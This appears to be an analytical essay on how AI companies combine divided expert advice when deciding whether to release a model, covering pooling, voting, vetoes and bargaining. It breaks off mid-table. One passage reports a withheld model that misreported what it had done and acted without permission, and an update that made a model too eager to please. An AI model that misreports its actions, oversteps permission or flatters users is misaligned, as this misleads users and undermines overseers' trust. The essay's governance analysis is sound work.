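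The sample included at most ten safety researchers, mainly from one fellowship, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also asked about agreement with statements instead of asking for probabilities, so the survey can't show whether a gap like the one between adviser A's 2% and adviser B's 20% is typical.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities. Between September and November 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and then revise. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion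 in losses, or something comparably bad.

On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, or about 12% with practical, cost-effective safeguards. These averages don't show how sharply the experts disagreed about catastrophe, even after three rounds of discussion. They disagreed more about risks without precedents, such as misaligned AI, than about risks like cybercrime.

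The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field. Earlier research found that specialists often consider extreme outcomes more likely than people with strong forecasting records do. The panel's estimates cover the effects of AI worldwide, so a developer can't use them in place of A's and B's estimates for one model.

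Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could settle, from disagreement about who should be responsible for it, which is largely about values. Averaging advisers' views is easier to defend for the first kind, because the average can approximate a fact.

### Averaging beliefs or recommendations

Suppose A and B agree that harm is convex (h = x²). A wants full release (x = 1) and B wants x = 0.25. The committee could average their preferred exposures and choose 0.625, or it could average their probabilities to get 11% and then calculate the best exposure, which is about 0.45. If the probability is 11%, a release at 0.625 is worth about 19.5 and a release at 0.45 is worth about 23.

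The loss is small here because net value changes slowly near its peak, but it can be much larger when harm is indivisible. In that case, A recommends full release and B recommends delay. A half release would bring half the benefit and all the risk. At the average probability, its value would be −60, compared with −10 for full release and 0 for delay.

A recommendation also contains less information than the estimate behind it. With convex harm, A would recommend full release at any probability up to 5%. If a worrying test result raised A's estimate from 2% to 5%, the average recommendation would stay at 0.625, but the average probability would rise to 12.5% and the best exposure would fall to 0.40.

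### Two ways to pool probabilities

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the advisers' probabilities. With equal weights, A's 2% and B's 20% chance of a catastrophe become 11%. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, which is easiest to do with odds when there are two possible outcomes. A's odds are 1 to 49 and B's are 1 to 4. The square root of 49 × 4 is 14, so the pooled odds are 1 to 14, or 6.7%.

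| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 11% | 6.7% |
| Value of full release | −10 | +33 |
| Best exposure if harm is convex | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If the only choices are full release and delay, the committee should delay under linear pooling and release under geometric pooling.

Linear pooling suits a committee that thinks one adviser is right and doesn't know which, as in the two-period example.

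Geometric pooling has the advantage that new evidence has the same effect whether the advisers consider it before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the model would cause a catastrophe as if it would not. The result doubles each adviser's odds of catastrophe, and the geometric pool becomes 1 to 7 in either order. Linear pooling gives 18.6% if A and B update before the committee averages their estimates, but 19.8% if the committee averages first.

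But geometric pooling lets one adviser override everybody else. If A says a catastrophe is impossible, the pooled probability is zero, however high B's estimate is. The result can also depend on whether the committee asks about catastrophe as a whole or asks about cyberattacks and biological weapons separately and adds the answers. Neither method is best for every purpose. A committee should choose one before it sees the estimates, so that members can't pick whichever produces the decision they want.

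### Shared evidence and weights

Weighting advisers equally can count the same evidence several times. Suppose three advisers say 2% because they all read the same test report, while B says 20% after running a separate trial of the safeguards. The average of the four estimates is 6.5%, which makes full release worth +35. Weighting the two bodies of evidence equally returns the average to 11% and the value to −10.

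Averaging can also understate what separate pieces of evidence show together. Suppose two advisers both start at 10%, run independent tests, and each lower their estimate to 5%. Both kinds of pooling give 5%. But if one reassuring test cuts the probability from 10% to 5%, two should cut it further, to about 2.4%. The committee therefore needs to know how each adviser reached an estimate, as well as the estimate itself.

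Weighting advisers by expertise is harder. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew more about the theory of AI risk than the other groups, but slightly less about practical machine learning, and a release decision needs both. With linear pooling, full release is worthwhile if B gets less than 44% of the weight, so a small change in who counts as an expert could change the decision.

### The median adviser

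Voting needs no weights, and it works well when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each adviser has a favourite exposure and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Convex harm produces such preferences. If a third adviser, C, puts the probability of a catastrophe at 11%, the favourite exposures are 0.25 for B, 0.45 for C and 1 for A.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median favourite then wins a majority vote against any alternative. B and C vote against any release wider than 0.45, and A and C vote against any narrower one.

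The median is also hard to manipulate. If B exaggerated by claiming 40%, the average of the three probabilities would rise from 11% to about 18%, and the best exposure would fall to 0.28, but the median would stay at 0.45. The median would also stay at 0.45 if B had good evidence for a much higher probability. If B's honest estimate were 50%, the average would be 21%. At that probability, a release at 0.45 would be worth only about 2, while the best exposure, 0.24, would be worth about 12.

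The median result also requires the options to lie on a single scale. A release involves separate limits on users, functions and volume, and advisers may care about different ones. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. When people vote on several limits at once, often no package of limits beats every other.

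### A voting cycle

Voting can also fail on a single scale. Suppose A and B still think harm is convex, but C thinks it saturates (h = √x). The committee considers three options, which the advisers value as follows:

| | Delay | x = 0.25 | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2%, convex harm) | 0 | +24 | +80 |
| B (20%, convex harm) | 0 | +12.5 | −100 |
| C (11%, saturating harm) | 0 | −30 | −10 |

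A and C prefer full release to the quarter release, A and B prefer the quarter release to delay, and B and C prefer delay to full release. Each adviser has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. A chair who wants delay can start with full release against the quarter release. Full release wins that vote, then loses to delay. Starting with the quarter release against delay leads to full release instead.

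Advisers can also vote strategically. If the chair first holds a vote between full release and the quarter release, A can see that full release would later lose to delay. A does better by voting for the quarter release, which then beats delay. An observer might take A's vote as support for a cautious launch, even though A still thinks full release is more than three times as valuable.

The cycle arises because C prefers both extremes to the middle while the others don't. The quarter release would beat both alternatives if C accepted that harm is convex, and delay would beat both if A and B accepted that harm saturates. A committee caught in a cycle may therefore learn more from investigating how harm changes with exposure than from voting again.

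It could also average the values in the table. This treats the three advisers as equally likely to be right about both the probability and the shape of harm. The quarter release then has the highest average, about +2, compared with 0 for delay and −10 for full release. Averaging avoids the cycle because it counts the size of the gain or loss each adviser expects, but an adviser can sway the result by exaggerating.

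### Vetoes and the unilateralist's curse

Sometimes one person or company can act without anyone else's agreement. Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing any model's weights would do more harm than good. Each developer judges this independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 67%.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic judgement decides the outcome, and it is likely to be too optimistic even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own estimates suggest. They could share evidence first or accept the group's judgement.

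The two graduates who published their own version of GPT-2 in 2019 could act alone. They may well have judged the danger correctly, since OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but their release made OpenAI's caution much less effective.

A veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic judgement decides. The table shows what happens if five advisers each independently have a 20% chance of misjudging a release.

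| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one adviser can approve it | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority must approve it | 6% | 6% |
| Any one adviser can veto it | 0.03% | 67% |

Suppose harmful and good releases are equally common, and blocking a good one causes a loss of 80, as A estimates. Majority voting then has a lower expected loss than individual vetoes unless a harmful release causes a loss of more than about 850. B estimates a loss of 100 from full release, far below that level. Vetoes could be the better rule for published weights that could help cause a much larger disaster.

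These figures probably overstate the difference between the rules. Advisers who read the same test report tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote gives less protection against error. The loss from a mistaken veto may also be less than 80 if the committee can reconsider it the following month.

### What a veto protects

A veto favours the default, which isn't always the safer option. If the default is delay, adviser B can veto a release. But if the default is to launch on a fixed date, adviser A can veto any delay.

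*Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2013) points out that favoring the existing policy can prevent a society from learning whether a new one is better. The article extends Manski's earlier work on giving a new policy to part of the population, applying it to voting and to negotiation between two parties.

In the two-period example with proportional harm, a stage at x = 0.1 was worth +19 to a company that thought A and B equally likely to be right, because it might reveal which one was. B expects the stage to lose 10 and would veto it. The company would then get no evidence from use, and B would have no new reason to lift the veto in the next period. With a majority vote, A and a third adviser unsure which estimate was right could approve the stage.

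B's veto would still be right if the harm were indivisible, because the same stage was worth −80 to the company in that case. A company could keep the veto but require anyone who uses it to name the evidence that would change their mind. It could then look for that evidence in tests that don't involve customers.

### Who decides at AI companies

OpenAI gives its safety advisers no veto. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

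The chief executive or the designated decision-maker also appoints the group's members and its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a deeply divided group can still make a single recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. The decision rules don't require a record of who disagreed or why.

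OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. A dissenting adviser may be best placed to name those conditions, but the company can write the justification without recording the dissent.

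These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI was still applying it to Astra on 1 September. Who does the underlying work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see every one.

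Anthropic divides the power to block more widely. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version of the company's safety policy gives the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects some of the directors) each a "veto point" for large advances in capability. These vetoes may not cover every release. The blogger also notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

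In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and to approve the reviewers. This could expose disagreement if reviewers reach a different conclusion from the company. Anthropic has also expanded the channels for employees to report suspected breaches of the policy. But an adviser who thinks a release is unwise may have no breach to report.

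Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied less on judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Such a promise works as an automatic veto. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The unilateralist's curse supports part of this argument, because a careful vote inside one company can't stop another from acting. But it doesn't follow that the careful company should release its own model, since doing so may add to the danger.

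Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model with specified dangerous capabilities could become generally available only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. On paper, this requirement gives the body more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, although the strength of the check depends on who sits on the body and whether senior executives can replace them.

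Companies also have to combine separate risks, and Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often don't specify how. Suppose three specialists each review one danger, and each may approve a risk of up to 5%. All three report 4% and approve the release. If the dangers are independent, the total risk is about 11.5%, so full release in the running example is worth −15. The committee would wrongly approve it because nobody had the job of combining the risks. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know much less about how companies decide to use new models internally, where formal rules may be largely absent.

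### Cases of divided advice

Public accounts of release decisions seldom show how advisers voted. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026, are typical. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead without permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. The new model was better at persisting, which an adviser could have used to argue for release, but neither account reports whether anyone did.

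In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. Some expert testers had doubts about it, but OpenAI trusted a small user trial instead. Giving each user and tester one vote would have led to the same mistake, because the users far outnumbered the testers. The testers' doubts deserved more weight because they were judging the model's behaviour rather than how much they liked it.

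OpenAI could learn from that disagreement because it knew what each group had said. A company that records only its final decision can't check later which advisers tend to be right. Catastrophes are too rare to test A's 2% against B's 20%, but the company could ask both advisers to predict smaller events that it can count, such as attempted attacks in the first month. After a few releases, it would have some evidence for giving one adviser's estimates more weight.

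## Bargaining among advisers

A company may need several releases to learn whose predictions deserve more weight. Until then, advisers whose consent it needs will have to negotiate. The outcome depends on their estimates and on what happens if the talks fail, so the same two advisers could agree on a limited release at one company and fail to agree at another.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain from an agreement and asks how much each should expect to get. The answer has to meet four conditions:

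- No other available agreement would be better for both people.
- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Measuring one person's gains in different units changes nothing.
- Removing options that the two would not have chosen changes nothing.

Only one rule, the Nash bargaining solution, meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the default. If either person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule favours agreements in which both gain.

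Nash assumes that the two bargainers are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Roth (1977) shows in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the weaker requirement that nobody accepts less than the default can replace the first condition. The model therefore suits a committee in which every adviser has a veto.

### Convex harm with delay as the default

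Adviser A puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, and adviser B puts it at 20%. If harm is convex (h = x²), a release at exposure x is worth 100x − 20x² to A and 100x − 200x² to B. Delay is worth 0 to both.

| Exposure | Gain to A | Gain to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (B's favourite) | 24 | 12.5 | 297 |
| 0.33 | 31 | 11 | 346 |
| 0.45 | 41 | 4.5 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (A's favourite) | 80 | −100 | B refuses |

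Both advisers want at least 0.25, and B refuses anything above 0.5, so they are bargaining only over values from 0.25 to 0.5. The product is largest at about 0.33.

Other rules give slightly different answers. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) start from different conditions and derive a solution that gives each person the same share of the most they could have gained. The most A could gain without losing B's consent is 45, and the most B could gain is 12.5. An exposure of 0.37 gives each of them about 76% of their maximum.

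### Why the pessimist's estimate counts for more

One person acting alone would choose an exposure of 0.33 if they put the probability of catastrophe at about 15%. That is above the plain average of 11%, and the reason lies in the product of the gains. Where the product is largest, a slightly wider release raises A's gain by the same percentage as it lowers B's. Writing V for an adviser's gain and V′ for its slope:

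V_A′/V_A + V_B′/V_B = 0

The formula divides each adviser's slope by that adviser's total gain and adds the results, so an adviser with a small gain gets a large weight. The weights here are proportional to 1/31 for A and 1/11 for B, or about 27% and 73%. Because an adviser's slope changes in proportion to their probability, the weighted average of the slopes is the slope for a single person whose probability is the weighted average of the two advisers' probabilities, 0.27 × 2% + 0.73 × 20%, or about 15%.

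Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, prove this for any number of experts with the same values but different beliefs. They call the imaginary single person the "Nash planner". If the experts' values differ too, the bargaining solution still exists, but Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo note in an appendix that no single compromise belief describes it.

B gets 73% of the weight because B has less to gain from a deal and so loses less by refusing. The weight doesn't reflect the quality of B's evidence, so the company shouldn't read the 15% as an improved estimate of the danger. If the company thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, it should prefer an exposure of 0.45, worth about 23 at a probability of 11%. The bargain is worth about 21 at the same probability, so the company loses only about 2 by letting the advisers negotiate.

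### Changing the harm curve or the default

The compromise at 0.33 depends on both convex harm and a default of delay. Changing either one removes it:

| Shape of harm | Outcome if the default is delay | Outcome if the default is full release |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Exposure of 0.33 | Full release |
| Proportional | Delay | Full release |
| Saturating | Delay | Full release |
| Indivisible | Delay | Full release |

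With proportional, saturating or indivisible harm, B expects every release to lose value and refuses them all. Full release is A's favourite option, so when it is the default, A accepts nothing less. This holds even with convex harm, because at A's estimate of 2% the harm is too small to justify denying anyone access.

Compromise becomes possible again if neither adviser knows what will happen if the talks fail. Suppose harm is proportional to exposure and the chief executive will decide if there is no agreement. A expects the chief executive to choose delay, and B expects full release. Relative to these expected outcomes, exposure x gives A a gain of 80x and B a gain of 100(1 − x), and the product of the two gains is largest at one half. The half release is worth +40 to A and −50 to B, and both prefer it to the outcome they expected. At a probability of 11%, it is still worth −5 to the company,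 so delay would be better for the company. If each adviser instead expected the chief executive to take their side, no exposure would satisfy both.

### Bargaining before or after the evidence

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo mainly study what happens when evidence arrives. Experts can agree beforehand on what to decide after each possible result, or they can wait for the result and then bargain. Waiting is easier because nobody has to plan for results that never come, but it tends to make the group react too little to what it learns.

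Their "hard choices" example has two experts and two new medical procedures. Each procedure brings a gain if one theory is true and a larger loss if the other is true. Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 2, and keeping the current procedure is worth 0. The first expert is 80% confident in the theory that favours procedure 1, and the second is 80% confident in the theory that favours procedure 2. Each expects a gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from their own favourite and a loss of 1.4 from the other's, so without evidence the current procedure stays in place.

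Now suppose a study is coming. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of its result, as how many times more likely the result is under one theory than under the other. If the experts agree on a rule beforehand, their positions are symmetrical, so the Nash planner starts with even odds on the two theories. The planner adopts procedure 1 when the odds in its favour exceed 2 to 1, so the result must have a likelihood ratio above 2.

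If they wait, procedure 1 needs the consent of the second expert, who starts with odds of 4 to 1 against it. To bring those odds to 2 to 1 in favour, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 8. The required evidence grows with the experts' confidence:

| Each expert's confidence in their own theory | Ratio needed under a rule agreed beforehand | Ratio needed when they bargain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
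| 70% | 2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2 | 18 |
| 99% | 2 | 198 |

If both are certain, no evidence is ever enough.

Suppose the study points to the correct theory 75% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3. Under the rule agreed beforehand, the group follows the study and gains 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 on average, whichever theory is true. Experts who wait keep the current procedure and get 0. The advance rule is therefore better on average whatever anyone believes, which is a stronger result than both experts preferring it.

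But each expert accepted the rule partly because they expected the study to prove them right, so the rule has to be binding. If the study supports procedure 1, the second expert will still give the opposite theory a 57% probability, expect procedure 1 to lose about 0.7, and want to reopen the agreement.

If the experts agree on a rule before seeing the evidence, weight shifts towards the expert whose theory better predicted it. If they bargain afterwards, weight goes instead to whoever still expects to gain least, usually the expert least persuaded by the evidence.

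Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that later bargaining under-reacts when there are two possible states of the world and the available options form a smooth, curved range. They also show that, with more than two states, later bargaining between two experts wastes possible gains if the experts disagree enough. They assume throughout that the experts share the same values, know each other's beliefs, have no private evidence and agree on how likely each result would be under each theory. The last assumption is hard for a release committee to meet, because its members may disagree about whether a safety test measures anything useful.

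### Release conditions agreed in advance

A committee can apply the same idea by agreeing on a test and what to do after each result. Suppose A and B agree that the model carries a 25% risk of catastrophe if its safeguards are weak and none if they are strong. A puts the chance that they are weak at 8% and B at 80%, which gives their usual risk estimates of 2% and 20%. A test passes strong safeguards 90% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time.

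With proportional harm, B would refuse every unconditional release. But a pass on the test would lower B's estimate of the risk to under 8%, below the break-even level of 10%. The plan "release fully after a pass, otherwise delay" is worth +6 to B and +82 to A. Even A slightly prefers it to immediate full release, which is worth +80 to A, if the test is cheap and quick. B will agree only if a pass is at least six times as likely with strong safeguards as with weak ones.

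The test also helps when harm is convex. If A and B bargain after seeing the result, they choose an exposure of 0.86 after a pass and 0.25 after a fail. A expects this to be worth 74 and B expects 15, compared with 31 and 11 if they bargain without a test. Fixing the exposures beforehand at 0.90 and 0.21 would add much less, about 3 for A and less than 0.1 for B. The under-reaction that comes from bargaining after the result loses little value here because the advisers can adjust exposure instead of having to choose between all and nothing.

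AI companies have used a version of this since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay if the mitigations aren't ready. People can support such a promise while disagreeing about whether the danger is imminent, because they need to agree only on what they would do if it came. A expects the model to pass and so thinks the condition will make almost no difference, while B thinks it will probably stop the release.

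Anthropic's experience shows how such conditions can fail. Anthropic says its policy did push the company to build stronger safeguards, but that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added the safeguards despite this uncertainty. A committee could similarly state in its plan that an unclear result counts as a fail.

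GovAI points to two more weaknesses in Anthropic's old policy. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. The company also had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a capability threshold, because passing one could trigger expensive measures or a pause. Having someone else judge the result would reduce that incentive.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because of competition, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. People outside the company had relied on the promise. A participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had on more than a dozen occasions described the policy as binding. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's advance rule has to prevent this kind of renegotiation. An adviser in B's position who accepts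 a release now in return for a future condition gets a promise that the company can later withdraw.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short. thezvi quotes a report that the company hoped to train the same base model further for future releases. A developer may find it easier to accept the loss from applying a standard when it can reuse most of the work.

Making release conditional on a test is better than compromising on a partial release when the test could move the more reluctant adviser's risk estimate past the break-even level without exposing the public to the danger. The condition helps little if the advisers disagree about something no practical test can measure, such as how many criminal groups will try to misuse the model.

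### Bets on who is right

A condition can also give more influence to the adviser whose predictions come true. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, while Bob is 90% sure they will show a green one. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from an even split.

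Critch proves that when people with different beliefs build a machine to act for them, any plan that can't be changed to benefit them all must, over time, give more priority to the goals of whoever better predicts what the machine observes. A and B could likewise agree to give more say over the next stage to whoever better predicts attempted attacks.

The cake example also shows why an organisation should be wary of such deals. An even split gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, but the bet always lowers the total to 30, with one of them getting everything and the other nothing. Both expect to gain only because they disagree. The medical rule instead uses the disagreement to reach a better decision whichever theory is true. Giving more say to the better forecaster may do the same for a company, if skill at predicting small attacks carries over to larger dangers.

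### Lotteries between the extremes

In Nash's model, the parties may also settle a dispute by chance, by agreeing on a lottery that picks which of them benefits.

With convex harm, a middle exposure is better than a lottery. A release at 0.33 is worth 31 to A and 11 to B, while a lottery with a 33% chance of full release is worth 26 to A and −33 to B. With proportional harm, the two have the same expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, find the same equivalence for a donor undecided between two causes. When value rises in proportion to spending, the Nash solution ranks splitting the budget equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

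A lottery can be better than any middle exposure when harm saturates, but only if the default leaves both advisers something to gain. Suppose the chief executive has announced that the company will serve a quarter of the users unless A and B agree on something else. With h = √x, this default is worth +15 to A and −75 to B. Every wider release is worse for B and every narrower one is worse for A, so they would not agree on any other exposure. The Nash solution is a lottery with a 47% chance of full release and a 53% chance of delay, worth about +38 to A and −47 to B.

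The lottery leaves both advisers much better off, but it is still a poor result for the company. At a probability of 11%, the quarter release is worth −30, the lottery about −5 and delay 0. The lottery mainly makes up for a badly chosen default, which the chief executive could have avoided by choosing delay. The adviser who loses the draw also has every reason to ask for another round of talks.

### Concessions on other matters

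Advisers can also trade one decision for another. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, because each gives up a set of things that the other values more.

Security spending could play this role in a release decision. Suppose harm is proportional and some of the danger comes from theft of the model's weights, which is equally likely with or without a release. Theft accounts for 6 of B's 20 percentage points of risk and half a point of A's 2. The company could remove this risk at a cost of 10.

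| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Full release alone | +85 | −40 |
| Security spending alone | −5 | +50 |
| Both together | +80 | +10 |

Each adviser would reject the other's proposal by itself, but both gain from the package. Without the spending, no partial release would benefit both, because B expects any such release to lose value. The Nash solution would combine the spending with an exposure of about 0.65, worth 51 to A and 24 to B. Because harm is proportional to exposure, limiting the number of users has no special safety advantage, and keeping exposure below 1 is just one of the concessions A makes to get B's consent.

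Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much people can lose by settling such matters separately. In their example, a person torn between two moral theories faces two decisions, and each theory has much more at stake in a different one. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each prevails on the one that matters more to it and scores 9 out of a possible 10. If a coin toss settles each decision separately, each theory scores 0 on average.

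Trades work best when the advisers care about different things and the company can verify that each side has done what it promised. They also tempt advisers to block useful measures to win concessions. Averaging the two advisers' estimates gives theft a probability of 3.25% and an expected loss of 32.5, so the company should spend 10 to prevent it whatever it decides about the release. If A blocks the spending until B concedes, the weights remain exposed to theft in the meantime.

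### Threats, unequal power and misstated estimates

In Nash's 1950 model, neither person can affect the other without their consent, but advisers often can, for instance by resigning in public. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to a wider class of situations, where threats can shape the default. Suppose harm is convex and A would count B's resignation as a loss of 20. If B credibly threatens to resign if the talks fail, A has more to gain from a deal, and the agreed exposure falls from 0.33 to 0.30. A threat by A to launch anyway would have a far larger effect, because it would make full release the default and leave B with nothing to bargain over.

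The agreement also depends on how much power each adviser has. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution that gives some parties more weight by raising each party's gain to an exponent before multiplying the gains. If A has twice B's weight, the exposure rises to 0.37. It can never exceed 0.5 while B keeps a veto, however much weight A has. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models bargainers who choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share. An adviser who fears deadlock may therefore concede too much, even with the better evidence.

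Advisers may also lie about their estimates. If the company applies the Nash solution to whatever A and B report, B can get its preferred exposure of 0.25 by claiming about 26% instead of 20%. This raises B's gain from 11 to 12.5 and lowers A's from 31 to 24. If B claimed 40%, the exposure would fall to 0.17 and B would be slightly worse off than if it had been honest. A can do little in return, since even claiming 0% raises the exposure only from 0.329 to 0.333. The lower estimate is already close to 0%, so this kind of bargaining rewards exaggerating danger more than exaggerating safety.

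Research on related problems suggests that dishonest reports are hard to avoid. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) models people who report their beliefs and then trade risks. Whenever they trade in equilibrium, their reported beliefs differ from their actual ones. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a society that pools people's stated probabilities and invests based on the result. It identifies which pooling rules can still achieve their purpose when people report strategically.

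Advisers can misstate their alternatives as well as their beliefs. Critch warns that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal to win a larger concession. For example, A might claim that the chief executive has already promised to launch. The company can prevent that bluff by stating the default in writing before the talks begin.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) generalises Nash's solution to people with private information, using agreements under which neither gains by lying. Under such agreements, the parties can have to give up some of the gains available if everyone were known to be honest. A release committee could reduce the problem more simply by asking for the reasoning behind each estimate. B would find it harder to raise an estimate from 20% to 26% if asked for separate probabilities of an attempted attack, a failure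 of the safeguards and a failure of the defenders.

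## Why people choose the middle option

Advisers can settle on a limited release even without bargaining, because people tend to prefer an option that lies between two others. Psychologists call this the compromise effect. An option gains support when the list changes so that it moves from one end to the middle. For example, people choosing between a one-mile hike and a four-mile hike may be more likely to choose four miles if someone adds a seven-mile hike. Limited release lies between delay and full release, regardless of what the model can do.

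### Calculators and cameras

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students to choose among everyday products that differed in two ways. One calculator had 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair within two years. When it was the middle option, between a simpler, more reliable calculator and a more elaborate, less reliable one, 48% chose it. Only 26% chose it when both alternatives were more elaborate and less reliable. Across 11 such comparisons, a product's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

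In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) report 22 experiments, each with 100 to 220 participants. In one, some people chose between two cameras, while others could also choose a third, more expensive one.

| Price of camera | Share with two cameras | Share with three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | – | 21% |

When the $470 camera was added, the $170 camera lost more than half its share, even though the new camera was more like the $240 one and should have drawn buyers mainly from it. A person with a fixed ranking of the cameras has no reason to switch from the cheapest to the middle one just because a third is available.

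A middle option sometimes draws support mostly from one extreme. When people chose between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, 51% took the cheaper player. Adding a $65 player cut the cheapest player's share to 9%, but the most expensive player's share fell only from 49% to 43%. Simonson and Tversky suggest that buyers avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price because quality is the purpose of the purchase. By the same reasoning, if a committee sees safety as its main job, adding a limited release might take more support from full release than from delay.

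### Loss aversion and fear of criticism

Simonson and Tversky attribute the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equally large gain. They argue that people compare the options with one another and weigh each option's disadvantages more heavily than its advantages. A middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either extreme, while each extreme has a large disadvantage compared with the other.

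Suppose harm is proportional to exposure and everyone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. Delay, a half release and full release are then all worth 0. Suppose also that the committee compares the options in pairs and counts every disadvantage twice. Compared with delay, the half release adds 50 in benefit and 50 in expected harm, so it scores 50 − 100 = −50.

| Option | Compared with delay | Compared with half release | Compared with full release | Total |
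|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | – | −50 | −100 | −150 |
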